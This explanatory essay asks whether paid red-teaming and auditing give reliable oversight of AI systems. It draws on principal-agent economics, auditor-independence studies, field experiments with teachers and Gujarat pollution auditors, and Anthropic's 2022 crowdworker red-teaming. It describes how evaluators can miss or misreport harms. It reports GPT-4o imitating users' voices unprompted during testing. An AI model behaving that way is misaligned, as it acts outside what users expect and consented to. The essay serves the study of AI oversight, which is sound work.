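# Whether paid human red-teaming and auditing produce reliable oversight of AI systems

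## What paid checking is, and what economics predicts about it

AI companies pay people to attack, test and audit their systems, and governments and business customers pay for similar work. In some of these checks, outside specialists try to coax a system into dangerous behaviour before it goes on sale. Others are formal examinations that end in a written report. Developers cite the results as evidence that a system is safe enough to release, and lawmakers have begun to require such checks. Payment reliably produces hours of work, lists of failures and reports. Whether it also leads people to find and fix the most serious harms depends on what triggers the payment and who makes it. Economists studied both factors in other trades long before AI chatbots were sold.

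### The forms of paid checking

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its failures. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does red-teaming. Human red-teamers write prompts and judge the answers themselves. Developers also use AI models to generate attacks in bulk, sometimes starting from examples that people wrote.

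An audit examines a system or a company against stated claims or standards and produces a report that others may rely on. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly defines auditing as comparing an entity's past or present behaviour with standards, regulations or norms fixed beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a private auditing profession, distinguishes verification from evaluation within an audit. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. From here on, "evaluator" means any person or organisation outside the developer that tests or audits its systems, paid or unpaid.

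A bounty is an offer to pay anyone who demonstrates a failure of a specified kind. The attacks can look exactly like red-teaming, and Ahmad and colleagues count bounty prizes and public challenges as forms of it. But a bounty hunter is paid for findings, and only after someone accepts that the failure is real, while a red-teamer on an hourly rate or an auditor on a contract is paid for activity (hours, tasks or reports), whatever they uncover.

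In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) found that people in the field sometimes use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" for the same activity and sometimes for quite different ones. One person may ask for red-teaming to discover harms that nobody has thought of, while another may want to know whether a particular safeguard holds. These jobs need different testers and instructions, so if a contract or statute requires only "red-teaming", the seller can supply whichever is cheaper.

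### Who buys it, and why

Developers are the most obvious customers for paid checking. Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons why OpenAI uses outside testers: to discover new risks, to stress-test existing safeguards, to draw on expertise in fields such as medicine or regional politics, and to obtain an independent assessment that reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. A private memo would be enough for the first three purposes, but the fourth requires outsiders to believe the result.

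Other motives are commercial. A developer that finds a fault early may avoid an expensive incident, and Brundage and colleagues add that a credible audit can reassure business customers, serve as evidence in court and help to win government contracts. Business customers want a shared assessment so that each does not have to examine the system alone. Insurers want figures they can use to price policies, and investors want some protection against claims they cannot check. Governments buy AI systems and are responsible for public safety, but often have few technical staff.

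These buyers do not all want the same thing from an audit. An insurer loses money if an audit misses a serious fault, while a developer trying to close a sale may be content with an audit that finds nothing, at least until a missed fault comes to light. So it matters who pays. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessment organisations at the start of 2026 generally got their money from philanthropy and from the developers. When the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, this is called a client-pays model.

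### Four steps, each of which can fail

Oversight is reliable if it finds serious harms with high probability, reports them truthfully and leads to their correction. That requires somebody to look in the right place, find the harm, report it honestly and get someone to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A tester who always found the harm when looking in the right place would raise that only to about 51%.

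Whether checkers look in the right place is a matter of coverage, the share of possible kinds of harm they examine. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with access to non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by the model. Even a very good test of the model cannot reveal a fault in how the company decides what to release, yet Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading developer's safety culture.

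Finding problems takes skill as well as time, and the skill required is rising. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to get past the safeguards. Some harms are also hard to see because they are slow, diffuse, concealed or disputed, so no single test output shows them. For example, a chatbot may give an unobjectionable answer to every prompt while lonely users gradually come to depend on it.

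Evaluators need the developer's goodwill, which makes it harder for them to report truthfully. Developers mostly take part voluntarily, under private contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could make them lose access to the next model.

Someone then has to act on what the check finds. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same research, Bogen described cases in which an audit or test identified a problem and the response was roughly that it was interesting, but the work would go ahead anyway. She recommends settling the consequences of a bad result before the test begins. Ahmad and colleagues, writing from inside a developer, similarly concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding people to account for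 the risks it uncovers.

Economists studying auditing have mostly dealt with the two middle steps. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor both detects a material misstatement and reports it. This definition could leave out the first and last steps because rules cover both for US company accounts. Accounting standards fix what the auditor examines, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, would not accept accounts on which the auditor had given an adverse opinion. Most AI checking has no equivalent of either rule.

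### The multitask problem

The most useful theory of how payment affects a tester's effort comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They set out to explain why most employees earned fixed wages, when standard theory implied that employers should tie pay to performance wherever they could measure it. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and an employer can usually measure only some of them. The multitask problem is that a bonus on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Their leading example was a dispute about paying teachers by pupils' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the test covered.

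The model is easy to restate for an AI tester. She puts effort v into visible failures and effort h into hidden harms. The buyer cannot observe either directly, but sees a signal x, say a count of successful attacks, which equals v plus some random noise. No signal exists for h. Her pay follows a straight-line rule:

pay = β + αx

Here β is a fixed sum and α is the bonus for each unit of the signal. Effort costs her C(v + h), so an hour on one task tires her exactly as much as an hour on the other. She also dislikes uncertain income, which takes ½rα²σ² off the value of the deal to her, where r is her aversion to risk and σ² the variance of the noise. What she maximises is therefore

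β + αv − C(v + h) − ½rα²σ²

The buyer receives a benefit B(v, h) and chooses α to maximize the two parties' joint surplus. The fixed sum β only determines how they split that surplus.

If finding visible failures were the tester's whole job, the best bonus would be α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²), where B′ is the value of a little more effort and C″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring. The bonus shrinks as the signal gets noisier (higher σ²) or the tester more cautious (higher r), but it stays above zero.

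Once the hidden task is added, an extra hour on visible failures earns the tester α, while an extra hour on hidden harms takes the same effort and earns nothing. Any positive bonus therefore leads her to put all her effort into visible failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom then suppose that the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the buyer gets no benefit if h is zero. Under that assumption, any positive bonus makes the job worthless to the buyer. With no bonus, the tester has no financial reason to prefer either task, so she is willing to divide her effort as the buyer asks, and the job has some value. The best bonus is therefore zero. This holds even if the tester is indifferent to risk and the visible task is measured perfectly, because the problem comes from the hidden task being unmeasured.

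They use the argument to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the owner. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one. A commercial buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work, so the builder is less able to finish faster by doing careless work.

The case for a zero bonus depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that a worker takes some satisfaction in the job and will put in effort up to a certain limit for a fixed wage, needing a bonus only to go further. Economists had usually assumed that nobody works without an incentive, in which case a fixed fee would buy no effort. For AI testing, this may be the most important assumption in the paper. A biologist who worries about misuse will probably keep looking for hidden dangers on a flat fee, but someone who takes the work only for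 the income, and whose carelessness nobody can detect, may not. The theory does not determine how much effort testers will make without a bonus, so that has to be learned by observing real testers.

The second assumption, that the unmeasured task is essential, can also fail. If visible failures do enough damage on their own, a buyer may rationally pay a bonus for finding them and either accept the hidden harms or get someone else to look for those. Work on one task may also make the other easier. In the general version of the model, the best bonus on the measured task falls when work on it makes the other task more burdensome, and rises when it makes the other task easier. A tester who learns how a system behaves by breaking it in simple ways might later find subtle faults faster, so a bonus for simple breaks would help with both tasks. Which of these cases holds is an empirical question,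 and economists have tested related predictions in field experiments with teachers and pollution auditors.

The result supports paying for activity only when the pay resembles the fixed wage in the model. A salary or a flat fee matches that wage, and an hourly rate comes close if the tester cannot pad the hours. A fee per conversation or per completed report is a bonus on a measured signal, with the count of conversations or reports as x, so it rewards speed but not care.

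As a solution, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to measure to another, with weak ones. For AI, that would mean paying bounties to people who hunt for visible failures and fixed salaries to people who investigate slow or concealed harms, however many they find. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a pieceworker may always be able to work faster by taking less care within a single task, and the same is true of a tester deciding how long to spend on one strange answer.

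### What a hidden harm would have to pay

An invented example gives an idea of the sums. A tester can find a visible failure in 2 hours and earn 50 dollars for it, which comes to 25 dollars an hour. She could instead spend 20 hours investigating a suspected hidden harm, with a 25% chance of success. Those 20 hours would have brought in 500 dollars from visible failures. For the investigation to pay equally well on average, the prize multiplied by 0.25 must equal 500 dollars, so the prize has to be 2,000 dollars. That is forty times the price of a visible failure, for ten times the hours, and it only makes a risk-neutral tester indifferent. (A risk-neutral person cares about average earnings and not about how much they vary.)

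The buyer also has to accept the finding. Hidden harms are easy to dispute, because they may not reproduce on demand and reasonable people may disagree about whether they are harms. If the buyer accepts only one true finding in five, the chance that an investigation ends in payment drops to 5%, and the prize has to rise to 10,000 dollars.

| | Hours per attempt | Chance of payment | Payment needed to earn 25 dollars an hour |
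|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 2 | 100% | 50 dollars |
| Hidden harm, every true finding accepted | 20 | 25% | 2,000 dollars |
| Hidden harm, one true finding in five accepted | 20 | 5% | 10,000 dollars |

Few people who need the money for rent are indifferent to risk. Over 200 hours, our tester could earn 5,000 dollars from visible failures with near certainty. Ten investigations in the same time have the same average return at the prices above, but with the stricter acceptance rate she has a 60% chance of earning nothing. To choose the investigations, she would want a prize well above 10,000 dollars. As the acceptance rate approaches zero, the necessary prize grows without limit, and the example approaches the model's extreme case, a task with no usable signal.

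A buyer can respond by raising the prize or the acceptance rate, and raising the acceptance rate is often cheaper. Raising it from one in five to four in five cuts the break-even prize from 10,000 dollars to 2,500. But large prizes attract false and inflated claims, which is one reason buyers set strict acceptance rules. Developers and researchers have tried several compromises in real bounties.

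### When the client pays the auditor

So far the tester has had no reason to hide what she finds. An auditor may have one. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, summarise the argument that DeAngelo made about accountants: an auditor who expects future fees from a client has an incentive to report favourably in order to keep them. Against that stands the risk that the truth comes out later, at the cost of lawsuits and reputation. For an auditor who cares only about money, honesty pays when

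chance of being caught × penalty > future business lost through a bad report

Suppose that an unfavorable report would cost the auditor $200,000 in future business, and that a false clean report has a 5% chance of being exposed. To deter the false report, the penalty must exceed $4 million. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the penalty would only need to exceed $400,000. An outsider can raise that chance with a backcheck, which is a second, independent measurement of something the auditor has already reported on. Without backchecks, false reports are hardest to deter when the harm is hardest to see, because a false report about a slow or disputed harm may never be contradicted.

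DeAngelo argued that larger audit firms should be more independent, because a firm with many clients depends little on any one of them and stands to lose the others' business if it is caught compromising an audit.

There is evidence that depending on a client's fees does not always make auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis submitted their study to the SEC in 2000, while the regulator was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting services to the companies they audit. They looked at 6,747 US companies that used one of the five largest accounting firms, and grouped the audits by local office because losing a big client hurts an office far more than it hurts the whole firm. If fees bought leniency, auditors should have been most lenient with their office's biggest clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a client might not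 survive when the client was large relative to the office. Large clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors' fear for their reputation outweighed their dependence on fees.

That result counts against the crude view that whoever pays the auditor controls what the report says. But the study compares large clients with small ones and assumes that auditors treat the small ones objectively, so it could not detect leniency toward all paying clients. The auditors it describes also faced serious penalties: investors could sue for more than an accounting firm's annual revenue, and local businesses heard about botched audits. Brundage and colleagues are more critical of the same profession, and say that competition for clients' contracts led to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis.

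AI evaluators differ from both the large firms in DeAngelo's argument and the offices in the 1996 data. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so losing one of them could seriously hurt an evaluator of that size. A small organisation also can't lose more than it has, so a 4-million-dollar penalty does little to deter an auditor worth one million. Refusing fees solves only part of the problem, because the evaluator may still fear losing access to a company's next model.

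Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising, since an insurer loses money on an inaccurate audit. But they say there is little evidence on how such arrangements work in practice, and they decline to recommend one.

### Open-ended and structured work

Besides agreeing on a price, a buyer has to define the job. Bogen places assessments on a four-point scale from exploratory to specific. In an exploratory assessment, testers start from known risks but search widely, without a fixed list. A structured assessment covers a defined set of harms, a focused one investigates a single harm in depth, and a specific one compares a system with a particular metric or requirement. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same contrast in OpenAI's instructions to red-teamers. Those looking for new risks often get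 open-ended guidance and can test as they choose. In structured campaigns, OpenAI may set the subject areas, the kinds of attacker to imagine and the format of the results.

Structured work is much easier to write into a contract. The parties can list the harms, the number of tests and the date of the report, and anyone can check whether the evaluator delivered them. Exploratory work has no such test of completion. If three weeks of searching turn up nothing, the system may be sound, or the testers may have been idle or unlucky, and the buyer cannot tell which. Bogen notes that without standard methods it is harder to judge whether an exploratory effort was adequate. A company that runs its own open-ended assessment can also avoid the topics most relevant to its products.

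In the multitask model, structured testing produces a signal and exploration does not. Buyers who want to show value to a manager or a regulator will tend to order structured testing, and sellers will gladly supply it. Something similar seems to have happened in accountancy. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, cites research in which individual investors judged audits by the auditor's competence, while audit professionals judged them by compliance with auditing standards.

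Yet someone has to discover what a structured test should check for. When red-teamers tried the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues, describing their own employer's work, report that OpenAI then built safeguards and an evaluation that detects departures from the approved voice. A contract can now specify that test in a line, but a buyer would have had little reason to request it before the red-teamers heard the imitation.

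## Field experiments on conditional pay: teachers and pollution auditors

Economists have tested how pay affects effort and honesty by changing the terms for randomly chosen workers and comparing them with workers on the old terms. Their experiments with teachers are relevant to the multitask problem, because schools are meant to help pupils learn, but attendance and exam marks are easier to measure than learning. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is relevant to the client-pays model, and it also tested random assignment of auditors, central funding and backchecks.

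### Paying teachers to turn up

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, ran village schools with one teacher and about 20 pupils each. In August 2003 its teachers were absent 44% of the time, although the charity berated frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied what happened when the charity tied teachers' pay to attendance in *Incentives Work*.

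The charity Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly selected schools. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each school day, and the camera stamped each picture with a tamper-proof date and time. Seva Mandir based each teacher's salary on the number of valid days. The rule was nonlinear, so an extra day did not always add the same amount.

Absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the comparison schools, or nearly half the original rate. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The cameras were used both to monitor teachers and to set their pay, so either the monitoring or the pay could have reduced absence. To examine the effect of pay, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan modelled how teachers decide whether to work, and concluded that teachers responded strongly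 to the financial incentive.

The rule paid teachers for activity. It did not require them to teach well, or at all, and the multitask model allows for a teacher who takes the two photographs and does no teaching in between. Learning improved anyway, probably for two reasons. First, a village school with one teacher has no lessons when she stays at home, so attendance was the main thing missing. Second, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured task made the unmeasured one easier, because a teacher who had made the journey and had to stay for the closing photograph needed little extra effort to teach.

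The record was also hard to fake, and the employer could act on it. *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for such experiments, notes that the charity had more freedom and control over its schools than government schools allow.

The comparable situation in AI testing is a buyer paying for tests that nobody properly carries out. Paying for verified hours could help a good deal in that case. It would help less if the testers already work diligently but look in the wrong place.

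### Rewarding teachers for exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied Kenyan schools where teachers were absent from school 20% of the time and from their classrooms 27% of the time. Even when at school, some drank tea in the staff room during lessons. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, tried rewarding teachers for results.

The charity offered prizes to 50 schools, picked at random from 100 that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. It judged each school by the average marks of its pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the district's exams, with one set of prizes for high marks and another for improvement. All teachers of those grades in a winning school received the same prize, which ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical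 month's salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize.

The charity anticipated ways schools might game the formula. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away from the exam, it gave absent pupils 15 on each multiple-choice paper, less than the 25 they would probably get by guessing, and zero on the English essay. It also counted only pupils enrolled when the scheme began, to stop schools from recruiting clever ones.

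By the second year, the schools competing for prizes scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. About two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. Glewwe and colleagues show this by splitting the gain in two. If p is the share of pupils who sit the exam and T is their average mark, the school's average under the formula is

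pT + (1 − p) × 12.9

where 12.9 is the average mark the charity gave an absent pupil across the seven papers. The average mark of those who took part was 38, so each additional participant with that mark added about 25 points to the total. Participation rose by 7 percentage points. Among the 59% of pupils who sat the exam, marks rose by about 1.66 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of 12.2 marks gives

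(38 − 12.9)/12.2 × 0.070 + 0.59/12.2 × 1.66 = 0.144 + 0.080 = 0.224

which is close to the gain they measured directly. The dropout rate did not change, so the additional exam-takers were children who would have been in school anyway.

Marks on the district exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, although the evidence for this was only moderately strong. The charity also gave the pupils free exams of its own, with no prizes attached. In the second year, when most of the questions on these exams required a written answer, the effect was close to zero. Pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on the few hard multiple-choice questions. Their teachers had apparently taught them never to leave a multiple-choice question blank.

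Headmasters in the prize schools reported more exam-preparation sessions, but surprise visits found no improvement in teachers' attendance. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but when researchers asked the pupils, they found no difference from the comparison schools. This gap is a reason for caution about judging an AI audit by the auditor's own account of her diligence.

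In the year after the prizes ended, the prize schools had no significant lead on the formula. It is less clear whether the gains in exam marks lasted, because many pupils had left the sample by then. Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out either that the gains had lasted in full or that they had vanished. They also note that even during the scheme, the difference between its effects on the two kinds of exam was not statistically significant. J-PAL draws a firmer conclusion than these estimates support when it says, in its summary of the scheme, that the improvements dropped off and infers that exam preparation had added little or nothing to actual learning.

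The Kenyan results support a weaker claim than the usual one about teaching to the test. Teachers put extra effort into what the charity rewarded, and most of that effort probably did little for learning, but there is no sign that they neglected anything else. The multitask model's stronger prediction is that the unrewarded task suffers. *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013) reports evidence for this from an experiment in fifty public schools, which rewarded pupils, parents and teachers when pupils mastered objectives in mathematics. Mathematics scores rose and reading scores fell. Because pupils and parents were also paid, the fall in reading cannot be attributed to the teachers alone.

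Glewwe and colleagues cite an experiment in India with results more favourable to bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that paying teachers for higher marks also improved pupils' answers to unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and their results in subjects that carried no reward. The Kenyan and Indian schemes differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. In both countries, researchers checked whether the bonus had a wider effect by giving pupils tests that earned the teachers nothing. A buyer who pays red-teamers for successful attacks could similarly have someone else look for kinds of failure that carry no bonus.

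### What factory auditors in Gujarat reported

An honest report may get a client's factory closed, so pollution auditors face a temptation to lie that the teachers did not. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

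The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. As written, these rules are stricter than those most AI evaluators face.

The audits did not work, and everyone involved knew it. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use, so its staff barely reviewed them. Factory owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, and lost. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of local factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 (200 to 300 dollars). At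 those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test whether different terms would make auditors report honestly. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new terms. The rest kept hiring their own auditors.

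The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same points in a sample of factories, to learn how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors at factories on the old terms did not know that these backchecks might happen.

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors on the old terms reported that 93% of factories met it, but 59% of the backcheck readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures also bunched just under the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

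The engineers did not find the same cluster. They would have if it had a cause other than fraud, such as factory managers cleaning up just enough to pass or a friendly regulator setting the limit where most factories already were. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring, because that was cheaper than documenting an excellent result.

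Across all the pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings met the standard. The auditors put the share 29 percentage points higher.

### The new terms

Under the new terms, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor from a central pool they had raised for the study, so the factory paid nothing. The fee was fixed in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that rechecks could happen but not where. If readings were selected independently, an auditor who invented ten of them would face an 89% chance that at least one would be rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

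In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

and averaged the results, first within water and air pollutants and then across the two. A score of zero meant that, on average, the auditor agreed with the engineers. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000, and the researchers spent no more on fees per audit than in the first year.

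The new arrangement changed both sides of the inequality in the honesty condition. A factory could no longer sack its auditor for an unfavorable report, so an honest auditor stood to lose little future business, and the backchecks made a false report much more likely to be discovered. At first, inaccuracy carried no stated penalty, though auditors may have expected the regulator to drop anyone whose figures were consistently wrong.

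### Reports became more truthful and the dirtiest factories cleaned up

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that backchecks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

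Some false reporting remained, since auditors on the new terms still placed far more particle readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

Some firms audited both groups of factories at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself to test whether the new terms had simply attracted better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit when it worked on the new terms. This is good evidence that the terms of the job affected what auditors wrote, and that the false reports did not come only from firms too incompetent to take a sample. When the researchers compared audits directly with backchecks, using a much smaller sample, the within-firm estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

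Higher pay alone does not seem to explain the auditors' honesty either. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the researchers estimated that an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, sampling and laboratory work, so the typical auditor may have earned less per audit by doing the job properly.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups, including factories that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group where the new terms had applied. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the overall difference larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings,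 the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and many of them remained over the limit. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the standard, but in under 10% of cases for factories less than one and a half times over. Moderately dirty factories therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and on average their pollution did not change.

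Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of about 1,300 dollars per factory and benefits of about 7,300 dollars from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of what factories spent on reducing pollution. They followed the scheme for only two years, and note that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

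### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect. Every factory on the new terms got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and there were too few factories to test each part separately. Knowing the answer would be useful because some of the changes are much easier to copy than others.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or pass some of the money back to the factory. If factories could still choose their auditors, backchecks alone would be weak, and so would central payment, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

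The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at the factories on the new terms had been falling through the first year, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at these factories, with no such jump at the comparison factories. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution and that the bonus reduced or ended the practice. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed.

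There is less evidence on the backchecks. In the final season, auditors working on the old terms reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their factories, perhaps because they realised that their work on the old terms could be checked too. Someone who wants to copy only one part of the package therefore has weak evidence for preferring backchecks or accuracy pay, and no evidence that either would work as well alone as the full package.

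### Inspectors in other trades

Gujarat's old system was typical of private auditing. Food safety, timber, flowers and carbon offsets all have private auditors, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. India's national system of environmental impact assessments had a similar conflict of interest. They quote a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

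These findings are hard to reconcile with the study by Reynolds and Francis, in which the big accounting firms were, if anything, tougher on the clients that mattered most to them. Reputation may explain some of the difference. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to be more careful in markets dominated by a few firms, whose reputations are worth protecting. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they doubt that reputation is enough on its own, because even very concentrated audit markets in the United States had not kept reports reliably accurate without regulatory oversight.

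### What carries over to AI

Backchecks would suit some AI tests well. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed version of a model, and an auditor puts 500 dangerous requests to it and reports that it complied with five. A second team puts the same requests to the same version and counts 20. Models do not always give the same answer twice, but chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Pollution varies too, and the engineers in Gujarat typically took their samples ten days after the auditors, but they could still detect false reporting because they had many readings to compare. The second AI team would need the same model version, settings and safeguards, and at present it would usually have to get them from the developer.

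Many AI harms have no numerical standard like the pollution limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two honest evaluators could study whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different users, followed them for different lengths of time or defined dependence differently. A backcheck would reveal the disagreement but could not show which of them was careless or biased. Paying for accuracy could then do damage, because an evaluator whose bonus depends on matching a second opinion is safest reporting what she expects the other person to report. She would usually expect that to be the obvious failures, so she would have a reason to leave out anything strange she had noticed.

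Even a perfect backcheck only repeats a measurement that someone has already asked for. The Gujarat experiment made reporting more truthful, but it did not expand the list of pollutants tested. Auditors and engineers tested for the same short list, so both could have missed a poison that was not on it.

Random assignment and central payment do not require an agreed measurement. They remove an evaluator's reason to please the developer, whether she is counting dangerous answers or judging dependence. For harms that are hard to see, they may be the most useful part of the package. But the Gujarat experiment offers no direct evidence that they work without backchecks, because every auditor on the new terms was subject to these checks. Duflo and colleagues thought that unmonitored auditors would keep the extra money without changing their behaviour. AI evaluators who care about the harms they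 study might behave better, but the experiment did not test this.

The small number of AI developers and capable evaluators is also a problem. The researchers had between 34 and 42 audit firms to assign to hundreds of similar factories. In AI, each developer would soon meet the same evaluators again, and each evaluator would need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

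Finally, Gujarat's factories were legally required to file audits. A factory that filed none risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet around 30% of the factories in the study filed none in a given year. AI developers mostly submit to outside testing by choice, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline the test. Auditors reported more truthfully to the regulator on moderately dirty factories, but those factories went on polluting much as before. This suggests that even if AI developers accepted assigned evaluators and the reports became more honest, developers might change little without penalties.

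## Crowdworkers paid by the task to attack chatbots

Crowdworkers who attack a chatbot often decide what to look for as well as how hard to look, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had a short list of pollutants to measure. In an early case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, hired several hundred people online to attack its models between November 2021 and June 2022. Those models are long obsolete, but the case is well documented. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the pay, instructions and scoring in detail, and Anthropic published the attacks.

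### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States. It found 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Anthropic found that the Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage.

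The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a short list of example topics, but let them choose their own. Workers were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before each attack, they wrote a short description of their plan. After each message, they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. Anthropic did not define "harmful" because it considered the idea too complex and subjective, and left the judgment to the workers.

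In both groups, a worker earned the same whether an attack succeeded or failed, so nobody had a financial reason to exaggerate a success.

The workers made 38,961 attacks. Anthropic said the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The collection therefore mostly reflects the habits and interests of those 50 or so people. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful answers.

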